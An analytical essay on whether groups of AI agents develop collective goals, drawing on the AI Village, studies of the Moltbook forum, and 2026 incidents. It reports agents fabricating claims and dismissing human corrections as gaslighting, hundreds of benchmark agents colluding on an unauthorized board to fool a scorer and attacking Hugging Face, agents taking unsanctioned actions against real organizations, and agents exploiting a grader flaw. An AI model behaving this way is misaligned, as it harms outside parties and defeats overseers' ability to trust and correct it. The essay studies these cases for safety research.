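The AI Village is a group of agents from competing companies that has worked in public every weekday since April 1, 2025. The AI Digest, an initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs it. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and that all of them share a group chat. After every 40 actions, an agent writes down what to remember, and it condenses these notes when they grow too long. The Village started with four agents running for two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich described it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

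The organizers usually set a new goal each week, such as holding an event, playing a chess tournament or reducing global poverty. In some weeks, each agent chooses its own goal instead. Most of the Village's aims therefore come from the instructions given to its members.

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports the results of the project's first nine months. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to a park for a performance of a story they had written, and sold $200 of merchandise. These results don't show that teamwork helped, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the charity money, the agents competed with one another to sell the merchandise, and human viewers could advise them in the chat during the first two projects. The organizers also gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as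 the whole Village. These trials are the closest the project has to a single-agent baseline, but the organizers published no figures for them.

Sharing information clearly changed the result in one case. In a week-long contest to play as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone, which spoiled the contest as a comparison of models. When the organizers repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it had tried.

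#### Who did what

The agents divided work loosely, mostly by website or tool. In the 2025 fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the donation page and built a Twitter following, o1 posted on Reddit until the site banned it, and Gemini 2.5 kept to searching and sharing files. The clearest gain from mixing models is that DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't process images, sometimes asks other agents to do jobs that require seeing a screen.

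They also repeated a lot of work. According to Kozobarich, agents write guides for newcomers without telling newcomers about them, and record lessons they later have to relearn. They can search the Village's history, but they seldom use it.

#### False claims and bandwagons

While the agents were planning the 2025 event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and each spent more than eight hours searching for it. The organizers removed o3 after months of similar episodes.

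A false claim can also grow as agents write it into their notes. When the agents offered nonprofits a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, the charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

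In another case, agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, they treated the correction as gaslighting. One agent's later history of the Village describes this as the moment the agents chose to trust their "collective experience" over the people in charge. The belief belonged to the group in that a written record could pass it on to agents that joined later. But the belief concerned the past, and it did not lead the agents to adopt any new aim.

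Agents also copy one another's plans and moods. When one agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others tend to stop too. In one case, the organizers gave the agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks and encouraged them to suggest uses for it. Each agent praised the last idea and added to it, and within five minutes a proposed scavenger hunt had become a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones, but the project then collapsed.

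#### Two fundraisers

In 2026 the organizers gave the same charity goal to much more capable models. According to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), the agents built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

The main reason was that fewer people were watching, and viewers had been the main donors in 2025. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, and agents had become less of a novelty. The Village's agents had also spent the previous week talking to outside agents, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Kozobarich adds that rules limited the agents' contact with strangers, and that the agents worked harder to prove the donation links were genuine than to reach donors.

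The totals from the two fundraisers can't show whether the group got better or worse, because too much else changed between them. The organizers replaced most of the models, lost much of the audience, and changed what agents could do without permission. Binksmith and Tekofsky even disagree about when viewers lost access to the chat. Binksmith puts it in August 2025, and Tekofsky puts it midway through the merchandise contest, before July. The Village also has only one copy of nearly every model, so an agent's unusual behavior could come from the model or from something that copy wrote in its notes.

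The Village's membership changes, which makes it a good place to look for aims that outlast particular members, but nobody has tested this systematically. Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser and soon did what the others were doing, posting repeatedly on message boards for AI agents and then waiting. It may have learned this from the group, or it might have done the same thing alone. Giving a newcomer the same goal without access to the chat would help show which. Giving the same goal in the same week to the whole Village, a single agent, and several agents working separately would also test the group's performance.

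### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion forum similar to Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and invented a secret language. But security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that people could post as any agent. To learn about groups from Moltbook, researchers have to establish both whether agents influenced one another and whether the agents or their owners decided what to post. Two studies each address one of these questions.

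#### Whether agents influenced one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which let them measure how similar two posts are. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they calculated

influence = similarity of the agent's next 20 posts to that post − similarity of its previous 20 posts to it

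If commenting on a post changes what an agent writes about, this figure should usually be positive. They made the same calculation for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, because agents might all take up a topic at once without influencing one another. Both sets of results centered on zero.

They also tested whether agents learn from votes by checking whether each agent's next ten posts moved toward the most popular of its previous ten and away from the least popular. The result was almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random. No lasting leaders appeared either, since the few most prominent agents changed from day to day.

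This is good evidence against a strong general influence, but the tests concern only what agents write about, and an average could hide an effect on a few agents. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, did find some social effects. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and then drifted from their stated personas, and threads that began with hostile posts attracted more hostile replies. Both studies can be right, because an agent can post more often, or lose its persona, without moving toward what other agents write. Neither of these results separates the agents' behavior from their owners' influence, since an owner who sees a popular post may tell the agent to write more.

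#### Whether the agents decided what to post

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to separate the two. (This is Ning Li of Tsinghua University, who did not take part in the study of influence.) The software that runs most Moltbook agents wakes them at regular intervals of at least four hours, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posting was:

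coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent whose gaps between posts are 3, 4 and 5 hours has a coefficient of variation of 0.2, and one whose gaps are 1, 1 and 10 hours has a coefficient of about 1.1. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by humans. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were influenced by humans, and the rest fell in between.

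Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six themes that had attracted worldwide attention. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Crustafarianism, the claims of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrencies all started with irregular accounts. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks.

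However, the method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. If it posts with probability p, its expected coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on a quarter of its wakings would have a coefficient of about 0.87 with no human involved, and would be classed as uncertain. Skipped posts can't easily explain coefficients above 1, but an outage or a changed schedule might.

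Li had no accounts known to be autonomous to check the labels against. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li reports in one place that the irregular accounts returned first, and in another that regularly scheduled agents resumed posting before their owners returned. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, although the evidence that people started the most famous themes is stronger.

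Moltbook's rules also shaped behavior that could look like a social trend. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that strict limits changed posting overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. Features of the posts that stayed the same, such as their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, probably came from the underlying models.

A chain message provides a more direct test of whether an idea can spread by itself. It told agents to post in a particular community, remember that instruction and copy the whole message into their future posts. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that seven apparently automated accounts produced most of the posts. Some ordinary agents obeyed the message, but there was no sign that their posts led others to obey it, and posting ended soon after the seven accounts stopped. Like the religion that priests spread in *Project Sid*, the message depended on members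 set up to promote it.

### Agents that joined forces to pass a test

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program by using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into in the required way. Many agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 went on to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

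Most of what outsiders know comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. An unreleased OpenAI model produced about 95 percent of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 percent.

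#### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours, some had worked out answers that would have earned one, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would reject answers not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The table shows the reasons, sometimes several per agent, that an analysis program found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

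| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, much as agents in the AI Village had searched for o3's imaginary contacts. Wijk and colleagues still judge that the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent could not have, partly because members could pool what they learned from experiments. No single agent received the same total budget, so this remains a judgment. It also concerns intermediate steps,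 since the investigators did not see the group reach its goal of finding a reliable way to fool the scorer.

#### What they said of one another

Agents were often excited to discover the board ("We've found other agents!"). They wrote of their "peers" and the "collective", and some called the group a swarm. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

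One agent declined to take part in the attack. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a peer objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The group also had some organization. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It had taken over this task from an earlier agent and received its file of findings. Other agents took charge of particular projects and developed rules for claiming work and vetoing risky steps.

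The analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, because there was far too much material for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the outlook of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. The researchers did not have time to check the table's labels in detail.

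#### Two smaller cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a looser form of cooperation the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing what it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used this material.

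AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete their assigned challenge. It had deliberately disabled some of the models' safeguards, and some faulty prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. They cooperated mostly by one agent leaving help for others, which is much weaker evidence of a group than the hundreds of agents that worked together in the OpenAI case.

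In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes an earlier episode, from June 2026, in which researchers found about 18,000 posts on a public website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on a web-search task. The agents asked one another for answers and pooled their results, again to do well on their assigned task.

### One group, or many copies with one aim

Neither OpenAI nor AISI had told its agents to cooperate, so these groups are better candidates for having collective goals than any group in the AI Village or on Moltbook. The answers to the four questions about collective goals are mixed.

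Every agent had instructions to solve its task, so the group's ultimate aim was not new. The instructions ruled out other approaches, so the aim of passing by any means went beyond them. But Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The members therefore seem to have had that aim before they met. The group contributed plans, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the assignments that agents gave one another, which count as instructions to the agents that received them.

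The projects outlasted some of their members. Agents handed on findings, newcomers joined work already in progress, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. But the newcomers were copies of the same models with the same kind of task, so they would have had the same goal anyway. Activity fell sharply when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time on July 12.

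The strongest evidence for a collective goal is that some members gave up their own tasks. The group needed information that an agent could obtain only by risking or ending its own run, and it recruited volunteers with little budget left. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and apparently went ahead after a peer pressed it to keep its promise. Another, with a very large budget left, hesitated because it would lose its own chance, but also agreed. These agents sacrificed more than the Mythos 5 agents that accepted the result of a contest, because they gained no truce in return.

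Many of the volunteers, though, believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, and an agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by helping others. The agent that had invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because it decided the risk to its score was too great. This suggests that agents with a chance of passing often put their own task first.

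Predicting behavior is the hardest of the four tests to apply. If each agent wanted only to pass, we wouldn't expect an agent with no chance of passing to spend its last effort on information for others. We would expect this if the agents had a group goal, but also if they had a habit of doing what other agents ask. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and Anderson reports that the company thinks this training was an important reason they deferred to one another. If so, the sacrifices came from a habit each copy already had when it joined the group.

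Anderson gives two readings of the case, that contact with the swarm made each agent behave worse, or that the swarm is itself an agent with worse aims than its members. The first reading needs fewer assumptions, because the members were nearly all copies of one model with one kind of aim, and each had practical reasons to share information. Still, the group's coordination and the volunteers' sacrifices went beyond what 1,200 separate agents would have done, so the group is best described as a joint project that served its members' common aim.

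Copies of a model do not always agree, even with the same instructions. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had 71 mathematics problems to solve and a prompt that forbade cheating. After the group had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 as solved. Nine agents exploited the flaw, five hesitated and then joined in, 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed.

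The five converts show that peers can change an agent's behavior. The split also suggests that OpenAI's group had so few dissenters because its message board mostly attracted agents that had already started to look for a way around the rules, whereas the DeepMind group included every agent.

An experimenter could separate the two readings by adding an agent that has an unrelated task, such as translating a document, and no score to improve. If it abandoned the translation to help the others fool the scorer, a shared goal of passing would not explain its behavior. The experimenter could then replace the other agents' messages with requests from a single scripted agent, which would show whether the added agent was adopting the group's aim or just following instructions.

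### Whether swarms become more ambitious

OpenAI's group kept to the narrow aim of getting information about a test. Its main coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing that would help with the scoring. Anderson nevertheless argues that rogue swarms will tend toward more ambitious goals than their members have.

The first concerns how swarms form. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing and access than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck and look for help. In the OpenAI case, agents mostly sought out others after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. Anderson expects this to change as models improve, because only the most ambitious goals will then be beyond a single agent. That seems right for difficult tasks, but better models will still meet impossible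 ones, so swarms could still form around something as minor as a broken test.

Goals may also drift within a swarm. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with ambitious ones have more reason to win over others, so ambitious goals should spread. Anderson considers this more speculative and accepts that OpenAI's swarm did not drift. Two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, a broader goal than getting one answer, but they wanted these for the test. Moltbook's chain message did not spread beyond the first agents that obeyed it, while useful tips spread quickly among OpenAI's agents. Agents may readily pass on what helps with their existing tasks and largely ignore the rest, which would make drift slow.

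The third reason is selection. If people or accidents shut down some swarms, the survivors will be the most persistent, and Anderson thinks they will also be more ambitious. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board without detecting it, and agents later set up another. But the agent that started the main board in July had no information about earlier ones. New copies with similar tasks had found the same solution again, so no swarm had survived. Persistence also doesn't require ambition, since thousands of agents all trying to pass a test can be very persistent.

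Researchers could measure drift directly in a closed environment by letting a group of agents cooperate on an ordinary task, adding one agent with a much larger goal, and removing it after a day. If the remaining agents, and newcomers that had never met the removed one, kept pursuing the larger goal at the expense of their assigned work, that would provide the evidence Anderson's argument lacks.
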